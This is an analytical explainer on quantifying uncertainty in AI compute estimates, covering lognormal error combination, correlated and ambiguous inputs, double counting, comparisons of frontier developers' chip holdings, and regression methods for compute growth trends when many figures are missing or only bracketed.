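Nearly every compute estimate comes from multiplying or dividing uncertain numbers, such as dividing revenue by price to get a chip count. If an analyst assumes a price 20% too low, the chip count comes out 25% too high, whether the company sold ten thousand chips or ten million. It therefore makes sense to state errors as factors.

### How errors combine

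An estimate accurate to within a factor of two has a range from half the central figure to double it. Both ends of that range are equally far from the central figure on a logarithmic scale, and the usual distribution for such errors is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). A normal distribution for the quantity itself fits large errors badly because it gives some probability to a negative number of chips. Until January 2026, Epoch AI used uniform distributions for AMD's chip prices and normal ones for Google's. It then switched both to lognormal, which barely changed the results.

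Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, and the variances of independent errors add. Suppose that the 90% intervals of two inputs extend by factors of f₁ and f₂ either way. The interval for their product, or for one divided by the other, then extends by a factor f:

(ln f)² = (ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)²

Two independent errors of a factor of 2 combine to a factor of about 2.7, not 4, because both inputs rarely err that far in the same direction at once. When one error is much larger than the others, it accounts for most of the combined error. A factor of 2 and a factor of 1.2 combine to only 2.05, so an analyst gains little by refining an input that is already fairly certain.

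The average of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median because the upper tail stretches further than the lower one. For the three confidence grades in Epoch AI's model database, which allow errors of a factor of 3, 10 and about 31, the average is 1.25, 2.7 and 9 times the median. Summing the medians of many poorly documented models therefore gives a much lower total than summing the averages. With a factor of 31, the average depends so heavily on a few very unlikely, large values that neither total is very reliable.

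Some errors do not scale with the quantity being estimated. OpenAI's rounding can move its power figure by up to 50 MW whatever the size of the fleet, so Epoch AI models this error as an amount in megawatts rather than as a multiplying factor. For shares, a lognormal distribution can produce impossible values above 100% because it has no upper limit. Epoch AI cuts the distribution off at 10% and 90% when estimating the fraction of Meta's chips that its AI laboratory used in 2025.

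### Google DeepMind by hand

Google had an estimated 3.42 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 2.62 to 4.55 million. Google DeepMind used an estimated 46% of them, with an interval of 32% to 67%. Multiplying the medians gives 1.57 million H100e.

The factor for each interval is the square root of its upper end divided by its lower end. That is √(4.55 / 2.62), or 1.32, for the chips and √(67 / 32), or 1.45, for the share. The rule for independent errors gives:

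ln f = √(0.276² + 0.369²) = 0.461, so f = 1.59

Dividing and multiplying 1.57 million by 1.59 gives a range of 0.99 to 2.49 million. Epoch AI instead used Monte Carlo sampling, which draws a random value for every input, calculates the result and repeats this many times. Its median was 1.58 million, with an interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million, so both ends of the hand-calculated range are within about 2% of the sampled ones.

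Multiplying the two lower ends together and the two upper ends together would have given 0.84 to 3.05 million. That is closer to a 98% interval than a 90% one, because the lower end combines an unusually low chip count for Google with an unusually small share for DeepMind, and the upper end combines the opposite extremes.

The estimate of chips in operation is itself the number that Google owned multiplied by the fraction it had installed. Separating these two inputs shows where the uncertainty comes from:

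| Input | Median (90% interval) | Factor either way | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips Google owned | 4.98 million H100e (4.25–5.85 million) | 1.17 | 12% |
| Fraction in operation | 69% (55–88%) | 1.26 | 25% |
| DeepMind's share | 46% (32–67%) | 1.45 | 63% |

If Google published an exact count of its chips, the interval for DeepMind would still run from about 1.0 to 2.4 million. If it instead published DeepMind's share, and that share was 46%, the interval would narrow to between 1.2 and 2.1 million. Google's statement that about half of its AI compute served its cloud business helps somewhat, but the company did not say whether it was measuring power, dollars or operations.

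The share can be roughly checked against the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet reported $16.76 billion of expenses in 2025 for "Alphabet-level activities", which it says primarily reflect shared AI research and development. Epoch AI thinks AI research was costing $15 billion to $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. If half of that paid for compute at $1 per H100e-hour, DeepMind had 0.86 to 1.14 million H100e for research alone. The medians in Epoch AI's model give DeepMind 0.97 million outside the cloud business, and that figure also has to cover Google's consumer chatbot. This suggests the share is somewhat above 46%. But the assumption that half the money went to compute is also a guess, and Epoch AI leaves this check out of its model.

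### Inputs that move together

The rule for combining errors assumes that the errors in different inputs are independent, which is often untrue. For example, Epoch AI's figure for DeepMind's share of Google's compute comes from separate guesses for the cloud and non-cloud parts. If Google favors DeepMind more than outsiders think, both guesses are probably too low.

Correlation measures how strongly two errors move together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for errors that always move in step. Epoch AI assumed a correlation of 0.5 between the two guesses, which gives the interval of 32% to 67% for DeepMind's overall share. The interval would be 30% to 71% with a correlation of 1 and about 34% to 63% with independent errors. The choice makes a modest difference here, and nobody has the data to measure the correlation.

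The direction of a correlation can also be unclear. Epoch AI sampled Google's holdings of Nvidia chips and of its own TPUs independently, which it calls a simplification. An error in the estimate of Google's total spending would push both estimates in the same direction. But if Google buys fewer Nvidia chips when it has more TPUs, the errors would partly cancel. Perfect positive correlation would widen the interval for the chips Google owned from 4.25–5.85 million H100e to about 4.0–6.1 million. This has little effect on the estimate for DeepMind, because the chip count contributes little of the variance.

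Epoch AI also sampled Anthropic's total power independently of the share used by Amazon's Trainium2 chips. The two are probably negatively correlated, because much of the evidence on the Trainium2 share comes from one campus of known size, which would make up a smaller share of a larger fleet. Ignoring this correlation again has little effect, since raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the median for Anthropic by only 15%, from 1.30 to 1.11 million H100e. Analysts can check how much an input affects the estimate before modeling its correlations.

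### Definitions with two possible meanings

When a company's disclosure could mean more than one thing, analysts describe the uncertainty with a mixture, which gives each meaning a probability and its own distribution. OpenAI's power figure, for example, covered either computing equipment or whole facilities. A single bell curve would describe this uncertainty poorly because no reading halfway between the two makes sense. On each draw, a Monte Carlo model picks a meaning at random, weighted by probability, and then samples from that meaning's distribution.

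Epoch AI gives the second meaning a 10% chance, so the multiplier it applies to OpenAI's figure has a median of 0.99 and a 90% interval of 0.73 to 1.05. The interval leaves out the lowest 5% of draws, which are the lower half of the draws for the second meaning. Its lower end is therefore the median for that meaning, 0.73.

The lower end therefore depends heavily on the probability the analyst picks. Giving the second meaning a 5% chance instead of 10% would raise the lower end from 0.73 to about 0.92, although the evidence is hardly enough to tell the two probabilities apart. Readers would learn more from a separate estimate for each meaning, along with its probability, than from one interval.

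An estimate's range should also reflect uncertainty about yes-or-no facts. Meta had signed contracts to rent chips by the end of 2025, but it is unclear whether any of those chips were running. Epoch AI gives a 25% chance that none were, and otherwise assumes Meta was spending at a rate of $0.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year. The resulting estimate ranges from zero to 279,000 H100e.

SpaceXAI had at least 554,000 H100e in its two Colossus data centers. Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance that part of a further 278,000 was also running, and adds 30,000 to 122,000 for other sites and rented chips. The median is 635,000 H100e, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. The interval extends 8% below the median and 24% above it, so the error needs a separate factor for each direction.

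### Adding up five developers

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 cover five developers:

| Developer | Median | 90% interval | A main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million | What its power figure includes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Its power, which a rival estimated |
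| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Whether a second cluster was running |

When Epoch AI announced the estimates, it gave SpaceXAI 615,000 H100e instead of 635,000, a difference too small to affect the sums below.

The sum of the medians, 6.1 million H100e, is slightly below the median of the total, by perhaps 0.1 million, because most of the intervals extend further above their medians than below.

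In a sum, errors combine as amounts instead of factors. If the errors are independent, the error in the total is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared half-widths of the intervals. The half-widths here are 0.47, 0.77, 0.44, 0.52 and 0.10 million, which gives a range of about ±1.1 million, or 18% of the total. If all five errors move together, the half-widths add up to about ±2.3 million, or 37%. The table of intervals does not show whether the errors are independent.

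The truth probably lies between the two, because the five estimates share several inputs. DeepMind's and Meta's both rely on estimates of Nvidia's sales and of the time it takes to install chips. OpenAI's uses the same installation lag to calculate its chip mix, and Anthropic's uses that mix. The power figures for OpenAI and Anthropic both come from OpenAI, so if OpenAI used the same misleading definition for both, both estimates are too high. Other errors would push two estimates in opposite directions. If Google rented more chips to Anthropic than Epoch AI thinks, fewer were left for DeepMind. With a correlation of 0.25 between every pair of estimates, the range would be about ±1.5 million.

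None of these ranges covers errors from converting chips to H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI warns that an H100e from one type of chip can be more or less useful than an H100e from another, depending on the task, and that the conversion works best for training.

Shared inputs also affect comparisons with a world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating worldwide at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. Dividing the five developers' 6.1 million by 12 million gives 51%, which seems to contradict the article's conclusion that they probably had less than half.

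That calculation is inconsistent because the 6.1 million figure is based on a lag of about one quarter. With a lag of two quarters, the estimates for OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta fall too, and the five developers have about 5.4 million H100e, or 45% of the world total. An analyst who changes an input shared by several estimates should change it in all of them.

### Counting the same chips twice

A total that includes both the owners and the users of chips will count rented chips twice. Epoch AI's medians imply that Anthropic used about 650,000 H100e of Nvidia chips and TPUs at the end of 2025, which it rented mainly from Google and Amazon. If all of them came from Google, adding Google's 3.42 million H100e to Anthropic's 1.19 million would count those 650,000 twice. Epoch AI avoids this by leaving chips that Google rents to others out of DeepMind's total.

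Capacity that cloud companies use to serve a developer's models is easy to miscount. In May 2026, Epoch AI wrote that including it would raise the totals for both OpenAI and Anthropic by about 25%. By September, Epoch AI was treating Anthropic's share as already included, since Anthropic pays for that compute. Applying the May adjustment to Anthropic's September total would therefore probably count about 300,000 H100e twice.

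Chip rentals became more complicated in 2026. By the middle of the year, SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in its two Colossus data centers. It had rented about 280,000 of these, perhaps more, to Anthropic in May, which left about 1.1 million for SpaceXAI. Google, which rents chips to Anthropic, also agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX starting in October. These deals don't affect a total for the end of 2025, but a later total that counts SpaceX's chips by owner and Anthropic's by user would count at least 280,000 H100e twice.

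Error intervals don't normally allow for double counting, which always raises the total and so doesn't average out as more companies are added. Epoch AI accidentally double-counted about 1 million H100e of Oracle's chips, nearly as much as the ±1.1 million margin on the five developers' total.

### Who had the most compute

OpenAI's median is 10% higher than DeepMind's, which makes OpenAI look like the leader. The probability that it really had more depends on the size of the gap compared with the combined error:

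z = ln(1.743 / 1.583) / √(0.170² + 0.282²) = 0.096 / 0.329 = 0.29

The numbers under the square root are the standard deviations of the two logarithms. To get each one, we divide the logarithm of the interval's factor by 1.645, because a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either way. In a normal distribution, a z of 0.29 gives a probability of about 0.62. OpenAI was therefore somewhat more likely than DeepMind to have had more compute, but a headline calling it the leader would have had almost a 40% chance of being wrong. The chance that OpenAI had more than all four of the others is about 0.56.

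Because the medians for this pair are so close, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors would raise the probability only to 0.65.

The order of two estimates can be fairly certain even when their intervals overlap. Anthropic's interval reaches 1.72 million H100e, well above the lower end of OpenAI's, but the same calculation gives a probability of 0.92 that OpenAI had more. That probability is probably too low, because both estimates start from power figures that OpenAI supplied, and if OpenAI misstated both in the same way, the error would largely cancel in the comparison. Epoch AI is almost certain that OpenAI had significantly more, partly because OpenAI raised about 50% more money than Anthropic in 2025.

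SpaceXAI ranks behind Meta's laboratory with a probability of about 0.9, which fits Epoch AI's description of it as "probably fifth". OpenAI's lead over SpaceXAI is secure, since the lower end of OpenAI's interval (1.25 million H100e) is above the upper end of SpaceXAI's (0.79 million). The formula gives a probability above 0.999, but at that level the chance of a mistake in the model matters more than the errors it includes. Even if OpenAI's power figure covered whole facilities, its fleet would have been larger than SpaceXAI's.

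All of these probabilities are approximations, because they treat each distribution as exactly lognormal.

### How the estimates have fared

Analysts can check whether 90% intervals contain the true value nine times in ten by comparing old estimates, with their original intervals, against figures that become available later. Few such comparisons exist for AI chips, and most are imperfect.

Epoch AI gives no error ranges for most of the estimates that can be checked, so the ranges in this table are reconstructions, except the one for Anthropic's spending, which is Epoch AI's own. The ranges for Nvidia include only the uncertainty in chip prices. Those for Trainium2 and Google's TPUs are based on the assumption that the first estimate had the same percentage uncertainty as a later one.

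| Quantity | Estimate | Comparison figure | Approximate 90% range | Within the range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips through October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | 3.8–4.9 million | Yes |
| Blackwell chips through October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | 2.2–2.9 million | No |
| Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 1.7–3.6 million | No |
| Google's TPU capacity (first estimate = 100) | 100 | 136 | 82–122 | No |
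| Anthropic's cloud spending in 2025 | $6.8 billion | $7.3 billion | $5.7–8.2 billion | Yes |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave his totals before Epoch AI launched its database, so the Nvidia comparisons don't test a prediction. Both totals are also round numbers. A true count of 4.3 million Hopper chips would round to 4 million, so the Hopper estimate may have no error.

Rounding can explain only part of the gap for Blackwell. Huang said 6 million, counting the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately. Epoch AI's estimate, counted the same way, would have been about 5 million. The lowest count that rounds to 6 million is 5.5 million, or 2.75 million chips. That would fall inside the reconstructed range, so the miss may be narrow.

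Epoch AI may have attributed too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. Reassigning the revenue from 300,000 Hopper chips to Blackwell would add about 220,000 Blackwell chips and close about half of the gap. The two errors partly cancel when measured in computing capacity, and Epoch AI's total for both generations is about 7% below the total implied by Huang's numbers.

Whether the Hopper range contains 4 million also depends on whether the quarterly errors are correlated. Epoch AI publishes its intervals by quarter, and for one early quarter it estimated Hopper sales of 6,106 chips, with an upper bound about 18% higher. Suppose a total sums twelve equal quarters with errors of that size. If the errors are independent, the total is uncertain by only about 5%, and a range around 4.3 million ends just above 4 million. If the errors move together, the total is as uncertain as each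 quarter, and the range extends well below 4 million. The second assumption is more realistic, because an analyst who has the price wrong in one quarter probably has it wrong in the next.

### A guess about Amazon's chips

The error for Trainium2 was much larger. Epoch AI first estimated the total number of these chips by counting those in Project Rainier, the data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic. It then divided that count by Rainier's share of all Trainium2 chips, which it had to guess. In March 2026, Epoch AI replaced its estimate of 2.5 million with Amazon's own count of 1.4 million.

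Epoch AI has since published a version of the Rainier model with ranges for each input. It puts about 1.03 million chips at two sites, and the midpoints of its ranges imply that those sites held about 58% of all Trainium2 chips. Its median total is 1.9 million, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure of 1.4 million is near the bottom of that interval, but this version came after Amazon's disclosure, so it should not count as a successful prediction. If Amazon's figure and the site counts are right, the two sites held 74% of the chips, so the original error may have come mostly from the guessed shares.

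Amazon's number has its own error range. The company said "over" 1.4 million chips, did not make clear whether they were running or only delivered, and gave the number five weeks after the end of the year. Epoch AI suggests allowing about 10% for these uncertainties.

Google has published no count of its TPUs, so the comparison is between an earlier estimate and a revised one that assumed faster switches between generations. The current interval extends about 22% either way. If the earlier interval was similarly wide, it did not contain the revised estimate. Such intervals cover uncertainty in the inputs, given the analyst's general picture of how production works. When that picture changes, the new estimate can easily fall outside the old interval.

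The figure for Anthropic's spending comes from Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Updated S-1* (2026), a weak source that describes a draft prospectus secondhand. It is 7% above the reported total that Epoch AI used to estimate Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2024. The published prospectus is firmer evidence. Epoch AI had estimated Anthropic's spending at the start of 2025 at about $3.6 billion a year. Tom's Hardware gives Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses for the first half of that year as $2.33 billion, or $4.66 billion at an annual rate. Starting from Epoch AI's estimate, spending would have averaged that rate over the half-year if it was growing about 2.7-fold a year, the same pace as in the totals Epoch AI had used.

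Five comparisons are too few to measure how often the intervals fail, and they are not a random sample, since changelogs record only the estimates that someone revised. The sizes of the errors are more informative. The estimates based on Nvidia's revenue were off by 7% and 15%, while the two that depended on a guessed share or mix of products were off by 36% and by a factor of 1.8.

DeepMind's share of Google's compute is also a guess. If such guesses can normally be off by a factor of 1.8, DeepMind's interval should widen from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e to about 0.9 to 2.8 million. The probability that OpenAI had more compute than DeepMind would still be about 0.6.

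### Fitting a model to the answer

In January 2026, Epoch AI found a bug that made its code use higher Hopper prices than intended. Fixing it lowered the prices and raised the estimated number of chips above what Nvidia had disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the total almost back to where it was before the fix.

Fitting the model to the disclosure was reasonable, but the disclosure can no longer test the model. Epoch AI calculates about $126 billion of Hopper revenue, while Huang said $100 billion. An analyst could choose a price of $31,500 so that $126 billion comes to exactly 4 million chips. If Huang's revenue figure was right, the true price was $25,000. The model would still return 4 million chips, because its revenue and price would be too high by the same proportion. But if the analyst then applied the $31,500 price to the next $10 billion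 of Hopper sales, the model would give about 317,000 chips when the true number was 400,000.

A fair test compares an estimate with a number that was not used to set its inputs, such as a later disclosure. The Blackwell total comes closer to a fair test because Epoch AI reports no similar adjustment to its Blackwell prices, and it is the Nvidia estimate that missed. The Trainium2 estimate is now Amazon's disclosed figure, so testing it would require another source.

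### When estimates agree

Two estimates can agree and both be wrong if they rely on the same source. In May 2026, Epoch AI put OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100e, Anthropic at 1 million or more and xAI, now SpaceXAI, at 600,000 to 700,000. The September estimates are nearly the same. But both sets use OpenAI's power disclosure, OpenAI's memo about Anthropic and the same data on the Colossus sites. Their agreement suggests the arithmetic is sound, but it adds almost no evidence that OpenAI's memo was accurate about Anthropic.

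The formula for averaging two estimates shows how little a shared source adds. If both have the same standard deviation σ on a logarithmic scale and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

standard deviation of the average = σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

Suppose two estimates are each good to within a factor of 1.5. If their errors are independent, their average is good to within a factor of 1.33. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the factor is 1.48, so the average is hardly better than either estimate alone.

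OpenAI's power and its cloud spending are better sources to combine because they measure different things. Averaging the two estimates, with more weight on the narrower one, gives about 1.7 million H100e, with an interval of 1.36 to 2.13 million if their errors are independent. Power alone gives a moderately wider interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

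## Fitting growth rates when many figures are missing

To estimate how fast training compute is growing, analysts plot each model's compute against its release date and fit a line. They use a logarithmic scale for compute, on which steady exponential growth is a straight line:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t

Here C is training compute and t is the date in years. The regression finds the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The slope, b, is in orders of magnitude per year, so compute grows by a factor of 10ᵇ each year. Growth of 4.5 times a year corresponds to a slope of 0.65, or a doubling every five and a half months.

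### Why rough points can give a usable slope

An error in one model's compute pulls the line up or down near that model's date. If the errors are independent, some pull up and others down, and their combined effect on the slope is small when there are many models over a long period. The standard error of the slope is:

standard error of b = σ / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the errors on the logarithmic scale, tᵢ is each model's date and t̄ is the average date. Suppose that compute actually grows 4.5 times a year and that an analyst has 40 models spread evenly over ten years. Each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the truth, so σ is 0.61. The 90% interval for the growth rate is then 4.0 to 5.1 times a year, even though each estimate is imprecise. With ten such models over five years, the interval widens to 2.9 to 7.1 times a year.

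The length of the period affects the error in the fitted slope more than the number of models does. Doubling the period halves the error, while getting the same reduction without a longer period takes four times as many models.

This illustration ignores real scatter. Developers train large and small models in the same year, so the points would not lie on a line even if every estimate were exact. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* fitted lines to data from 2010 to May 2024. Its mean squared errors imply that models were typically 1.8 orders of magnitude from the line in a broad sample, and about 0.7 in a sample of the largest models. With as much scatter as in the broad sample, 40 models over ten years would give an interval of 3.1 to 6.5.

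In that case, knowing every model's compute exactly would narrow the interval by only about 6%, because an error of a factor of ten in the estimates accounts for only about 11% of the variance around the line.

### Errors that do not average out

An error that is the same for every model cancels out of the growth rate, but one that grows with time does not. Suppose that estimates are right at the start of a five-year period and that underestimation then grows steadily until it reaches a factor of three. The apparent growth rate is the true rate divided by the fifth root of three:

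4.5 / 3^(1/5) = 3.6

More data of the same kind would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. With 400 models over the five years, each with compute estimated to within a factor of ten, the interval would be 3.3 to 3.9.

Drift of this kind is quite likely now. If reinforcement learning went from almost nothing to as much compute as pretraining over three years, an analyst who counted only pretraining would again estimate growth of 3.6 times a year when the true rate was 4.5. Estimates from benchmark scores could err in the other direction, because they tend to be too high for reasoning models. Mixing the two kinds of estimate cancels the errors only if they happen to be the same size.

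### The closed models of 2026

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) gives the most complete count of missing compute figures. It covers 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and takes most of its compute figures from Epoch AI. Costa found no figure for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had one. The figures include outside estimates, so a missing figure means that neither the developer nor anyone else had published a usable estimate.

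Costa calls his collection an audit sample, not a census, and lists four systems he knows he left out. He chose systems partly for the records he needed to compare compute with capability, which may help explain why all the open-weight systems have compute figures. His selection can't so easily explain why figures are missing for closed systems. All 19 of the closed systems without a compute figure had a result on METR's time-horizon test, which measures how long a task a model can complete, so we know roughly what they can do.

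The developers that disclose least also seem to train the largest models, so the absence of a compute figure is related to its size. Statisticians call this missing not at random, and Costa judges that the gaps are "unlikely to be ignorable". If the missing figures were a random sample, they would do little harm, since the analyst would just have fewer points. They would also be manageable if their absence depended only on things the analyst knows, such as the date or whether a model is closed, because the analyst could then compare each missing model with similar models that have figures. But no closed 2026 model has a figure to use for comparison.

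Missing figures can have a large effect on a trend. Suppose the largest closed and open models both use five times as much compute each year, but the open ones always use a fifth as much as the closed ones. If the largest model with an available compute figure is closed at the start of a five-year period and open at the end, compute will appear to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year instead of 5.

### Remedies for missing figures

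The usual remedies are to bound the missing values, impute them, fit separate trends, or use data on chips instead. To compare them, suppose a developer releases 11 models, one every six months for five years. Compute grows by a factor of exactly 4.5 each year, and the developer publishes no figures for the last three models.

Dropping those three models gives the right slope here only because growth did not change. The remaining eight provide no evidence about the last year and a half, the period readers probably care about most.

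An analyst can bound the growth rate by trying the lowest and highest plausible values for each missing model. If the estimates for the three missing models could each be too high or too low by a factor of ten, the growth rate could be anywhere from 2.7 to 7.4 times a year. If they could be off by a factor of three, the range is 3.5 to 5.7. The missing models affect the growth rate a lot because they are all at one end of the fitted line.

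The number of chips a developer has can be used to set an upper bound on a model's training compute. If OpenAI had used all of its estimated 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 for one 100-day training run, at 20% of the rated 8-bit speed, the run would have taken about 6×10²⁷ FLOP, or 12 times as much as Grok 4. The real number must be lower, since OpenAI also used chips to serve customers and run experiments. Lower bounds are harder to find now that a good benchmark score no longer implies a lot of pretraining.

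Imputation means estimating each missing value and then fitting the line as usual. Epoch AI did this when it compared Chinese models with others, using data from January 2025. It had no compute figures for 11 models of particular interest, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it estimated them from benchmark scores. Adding these estimates did not noticeably change the results. That is reassuring for 2024 models, but most of them predate reasoning models, which made such estimates much less reliable.

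The final interval also has to reflect the uncertainty in the imputed values. Analysts usually draw many plausible values for each missing figure, refit the line each time and look at the spread of slopes. Without this step, the interval can be much too narrow. In the example, filling in the last three models from the line through the first eight would leave the slope unchanged but narrow the interval by at least 38%, even though the filled-in values add no information.

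Imputing a missing figure from the trend can get the direction of a change wrong as well as its size, as it would have for GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. At a growth rate of 4.5 times a year, GPT-5 would have used nearly twice as much training compute as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less, because OpenAI had put its effort into post-training.

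Fitting a separate trend to each group avoids mixing models whose disclosure differs. In the same analysis, Epoch AI found that the compute of leading Chinese models had grown 2.9 times a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8 times a year for models from elsewhere. Splitting Costa's sample this way would give a well-supported trend for open models and a poorly supported one for closed models. The closed trend would rest on eight models spread over five years, none of them from 2026. With the usual scatter among large models, an estimate of 4.5 times a year would have a range of 2.5 to 8.2.

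The last option is to use data on chips, which Nvidia and Broadcom report every quarter even when their customers withhold figures. This avoids the gaps in disclosure, but chip data measure capacity rather than training compute. For some years the two moved together. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned systems consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. But the two can also diverge. OpenAI's capacity grew at least threefold in 2025, while the training compute of its main model, GPT-5, probably fell.

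Bounds seem the most honest choice for the closed models of 2026, even if the resulting range is too wide to support many conclusions. Chip data are better for judging whether developers still have the means to scale up. An analyst who uses imputation should at least also publish the result without the imputed models.

### Figures that give only a range

Some disclosures only narrow a model's compute to a range. For example, a developer may mention "months" of training or "trillions" of words, from which an outsider may be able to tell only that the model's compute exceeds some threshold. Epoch AI believed that more than 30 models had used over 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025 (*Data on AI Models*, 2025), but its exact figures for many large models are much less certain than that count.

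Suppose a report puts a model's compute between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. If every value in this range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation is 1/√12, or 0.29 orders of magnitude. An estimate with a 90% chance of being within a factor of three has the same standard deviation. A tenfold range is therefore about as precise as an estimate that Epoch AI grades "confident", for which it allows an error of a factor of three.

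The suitable method is interval regression. Instead of measuring the distance from each point to the line, it calculates how likely the line makes each bracket:

probability = Φ((U − a − b × t) / σ) − Φ((L − a − b × t) / σ)

L and U are the logarithms of the bracket's lower and upper ends, σ is the scatter of models around the line, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given point. The regression finds the a, b and σ that make the full set of reported brackets most likely. It can also include models with exact figures.

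For a bracket with no upper end, such as "more than 10²⁵", the first term is 1. Using a midpoint instead would be a serious mistake. If an analyst enters every such model as 3×10²⁵ FLOP, growth appears to stop once all the new models are in the top bracket. A frontier that grew 4.5 times a year from 10²⁵ would reach 9×10²⁶ after three years, about 30 times the value entered.

Brackets are worse for comparing models than for fitting trends. At a growth rate of 4.5 times a year, frontier compute takes about 18 months to cross a bracket, so a developer could train three successively larger models that all fall in the same one. Developers may also aim to finish just below a boundary, and the values within a bracket would then no longer be equally likely.

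Still, brackets for many models give a better estimate of a growth rate than exact figures for a few. With the usual scatter of large models, 40 bracketed reports over ten years would give an interval of 3.8 to 5.3 around a true rate of 4.5. Ten exact reports over the same period would give 3.4 to 5.9, even assuming the ten developers who reported were typical.

### Which models count as the frontier

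A growth rate also depends on which models the analyst includes. Epoch AI tried several definitions on the same database:

| Models included | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7–4.6 |
| Top ten by compute when released | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9–5.7 |
| Well above the average for their time | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7 times | 3.4–4.0 |
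| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times | 7.4–12.2 |
| OpenAI's main GPT models | Five models | 10.9 times | 4.0–62.6 |

A notable model is roughly one that set a record on a recognized benchmark, received more than 1,000 citations, had historical importance or attracted many users. The third row is Epoch AI's earlier definition of the frontier, which Epoch dropped because outliers and small models affected it too much.

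The intervals in the second and third rows don't overlap, although both describe "frontier" models over the same years. Each interval accounts for how much the slope might change with a somewhat different sample of models, but not for how much it might change if another analyst defined the frontier differently. Over five years, the difference between growth of 3.7 and 5.3 times a year compounds to a factor of six.

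Compute for language models grew quickly until about 2020 because they had started far behind the largest models of other kinds, such as game-playing systems, and were catching up. Since mid-2020, compute for the ten largest language models has grown by a factor of about 5.0 a year. An analyst who projected the earlier, faster rate forward would have mistaken catching up for growth at the frontier.

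The simplest definition of the frontier is the running maximum, which includes only models that set a new record. It gives very few points, and one bad estimate can distort the series for several years. If an analyst overestimates a record-holder by a factor of ten, true growth of 4.5 times a year takes 18 months to catch up, and every real record in that time is left out. Overestimated models are also more likely to appear as records. If ten models used the same compute and the analyst knew each to within a factor of three, the highest estimate would typically be almost three times too high.

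The growth rate of a running maximum also depends on where the series starts. Epoch AI's series for the largest AI data center begins with a Google site of 80,000 H100e in August 2024, followed three weeks later by xAI's Colossus 1 with 100,000. By June 2025 the maximum was 300,000. Calculated from the first and last points alone, growth is 4.6 times a year starting from the Google site but 3.9 times a year starting from Colossus 1.

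The rolling top ten, which includes every model that was among the ten largest when it came out, is a compromise that provides more points and depends less on any one of them. The number ten is arbitrary, but Epoch AI tried every number from 5 to 20 and got growth rates between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year. A rolling list needs data from before the period being studied, because otherwise the first ten models qualify automatically. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* starts its regression in 2019 but uses earlier systems to decide which 2019 systems made the list.

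A fixed compute threshold works badly for measuring growth. If an analyst includes only models above 10²³ FLOP, the early sample contains only unusually large models while the later one also includes ordinary models, so the fitted trend line will be too flat.

If GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, its effect on the trend depends on the definition used. A running maximum would leave GPT-5 out, so it would not show that OpenAI's newest main model used less compute. A series of OpenAI's main models would show a fall. A rolling top ten might include both models, and its slope would drop slightly.

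### Looking for a change in the trend

Analysts often want to know whether growth has sped up or slowed down. The standard approach is to fit a line with a bend in it, called a breakpoint, and see whether it describes the data much better than a straight line. A bent line always fits at least as well, so analysts apply a penalty for the extra numbers they have fitted. Epoch AI uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which can be written, apart from a constant, as:

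BIC = n × ln(mean squared error) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of models and k is the number of fitted values. The preferred fit has the lowest BIC. A breakpoint adds two fitted values (its date and the new slope), so with 100 models it lowers the BIC only if it reduces the mean squared error by more than about 9%.

Epoch AI tries a breakpoint in every month, lets the trend line jump as well as bend there, and keeps the fit with the lowest BIC, using other tests to decide close cases. It then repeats the whole search on 1,000 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random from the original AI models with some repeated and others left out. The spread of the results gives the interval.

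For the top ten models, this search found strong evidence of a slowdown around 2018. Since then, their compute has grown 4.2 times a year (interval 3.6 to 4.9). Epoch AI suggests that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed dedicated clusters, but is not confident in this explanation.

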